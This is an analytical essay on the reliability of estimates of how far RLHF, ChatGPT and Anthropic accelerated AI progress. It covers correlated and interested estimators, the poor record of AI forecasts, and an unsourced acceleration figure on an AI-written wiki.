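No estimate for powerful AI comes from a model fitted to data. Cottier came closest by extending trends in computing power, but he was estimating when a system like GPT-3 would arrive, and he weighted his three methods by judgement. Only Cottier gave confidence intervals. The other ranges have no probabilities attached, so Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks could be a 50% or a 90% interval.

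Many of the authors also knew one another or had followed the same arguments. Habryka said he had been arguing about RLHF with various people for two years, including a few times with Christiano. Greenblatt compared his figure with those of people he talked to. When their estimates are similar, the reason may be shared conversations more than separate evidence.

A standard formula gives a sense of how much this could matter. If n people estimate the same quantity, all equally well, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average is only as reliable as this many independent estimates:

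n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The table includes about a dozen people. If their estimates had a correlation of, for illustration, 0.5, 12 of them would provide as much information as fewer than two independent estimates (12 / 6.5).

Several of the people who gave estimates also had something at stake. Christiano and Pichai both gave low figures; Christiano was judging his own research, and Pichai had reason to say Google wasn't far behind. Habryka had long argued that RLHF would help companies sell AI, so a large effect from ChatGPT would prove him right. The commenter who put the community's effect at five years said they were very angry about what had happened. Forum threads may also attract people who think the effect was large, because those who think it was tiny have less reason to join in.

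Not everyone gave a figure that supported their conclusion. Greenblatt thought his group had sped up AI by up to three years, but that having the group at OpenAI was probably good overall. This suggests he didn't choose the number to fit his conclusion, though the number could still be wrong.

Habryka also suspected RLHF's defenders of inconsistency. He recalled that people working on it had argued that the work probably wouldn't happen without them. If so, they couldn't dismiss its harms by saying that someone else would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to come sooner or later, and that the benefit was starting on the next problem earlier. That is consistent as long as he uses the same head start to estimate both the benefits and the harms. If his work brought RLHF forward by two years, he should count both the two years of earlier safety research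 and any acceleration of AI from having RLHF two years earlier.

### How good forecasts of AI have been

A speed-up is the difference between an actual date and a hypothetical one, and forecasters have done badly even at predicting actual events, where their forecasts can eventually be checked. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated recent AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

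| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
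| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |

The first forecast, the median answer from more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, was about 28 years too late. Forecasters haven't underestimated everything, though. They were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment yet, and Todd may turn out to have predicted too much revenue.

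These mistakes may not matter much for a speed-up if they affect both dates equally. Suppose someone in 2023 expected powerful AI in 2040, or in 2042 without a certain lab. If it actually comes in 2030 and both forecasts were ten years too late, the speed-up is still two years. But if the forecast without the lab was right, and the forecaster had badly underestimated how fast the lab would push the field, the speed-up is 12 years.

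Underestimating the pace of progress can also lead someone to overestimate a speed-up, such as the one from ChatGPT's extra investment, because the same investment saves more time when growth is slow. So the poor forecasts suggest that the speed-up estimates are less reliable than their ranges imply, but we can't tell from them whether the estimates are too high or too low.

People who estimate how much later ChatGPT would have come out without OpenAI can't learn from their mistakes, because they never find out whether they were right. This makes their task different from forecasting, where predictions can be checked against what happened. By the end of 2025, for example, Todd had noticed that he was giving the faster trend too little weight and misreading benchmark scores, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

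### How figures change as they circulate

Readers drew opposite conclusions from Christiano's post before it contained any estimate of his own effect. Quoting only the main text, or only the footnote he added later, could now make him sound dismissive or contrite.

Christiano can't have added the footnote containing his figure before Nielsen criticised him in 2023, because it refers to that criticism. By the time LessWrong discussed Nielsen's notes that September, about ten other forum posts had linked to Christiano's post. Anyone who followed those links at the time would have seen no figure. People who now quote "a few days" as the effect of RLHF are mistaken, because the figure covers one person's work in four particular years, including his work on early language models.

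A figure can also appear without anyone having estimated it. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Impact Assessment Model*, a page on an AI-written wiki, gives an acceleration of "6-18 months" from Anthropic's part in the race. One table lists the confidence in this figure as very low, but the summary at the top repeats the figure without that rating. The summary also describes the effect as "adding" 6 to 18 months to timelines, which would literally mean that Anthropic delayed AI.

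The figure doesn't seem to have a source. Its only support is a link to another page on the same wiki. That page's summary gives figures for cuts in safety spending and for the risk that alignment fails, but none for months of acceleration. The closest estimate by a person is the 3 to 5 months from Karnofsky's critic. The wiki's creator had Claude write the wiki and has warned that a number without a citation might well be Claude's guess. This figure may therefore be a guess about Anthropic by a model that Anthropic made.

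The page then uses a wider range, from 3 to 24 months, in three scenarios, and estimates the cost of the acceleration at $500 million, $2 billion and $5 billion. It combines these figures with guesses about safety research, misuse and policy, and concludes that Anthropic does about $2.4 billion of net harm a year. Even its "clearly positive" scenario shows a loss of $50 million. Removing only the acceleration cost changes the annual total to a gain of $12.5 million.
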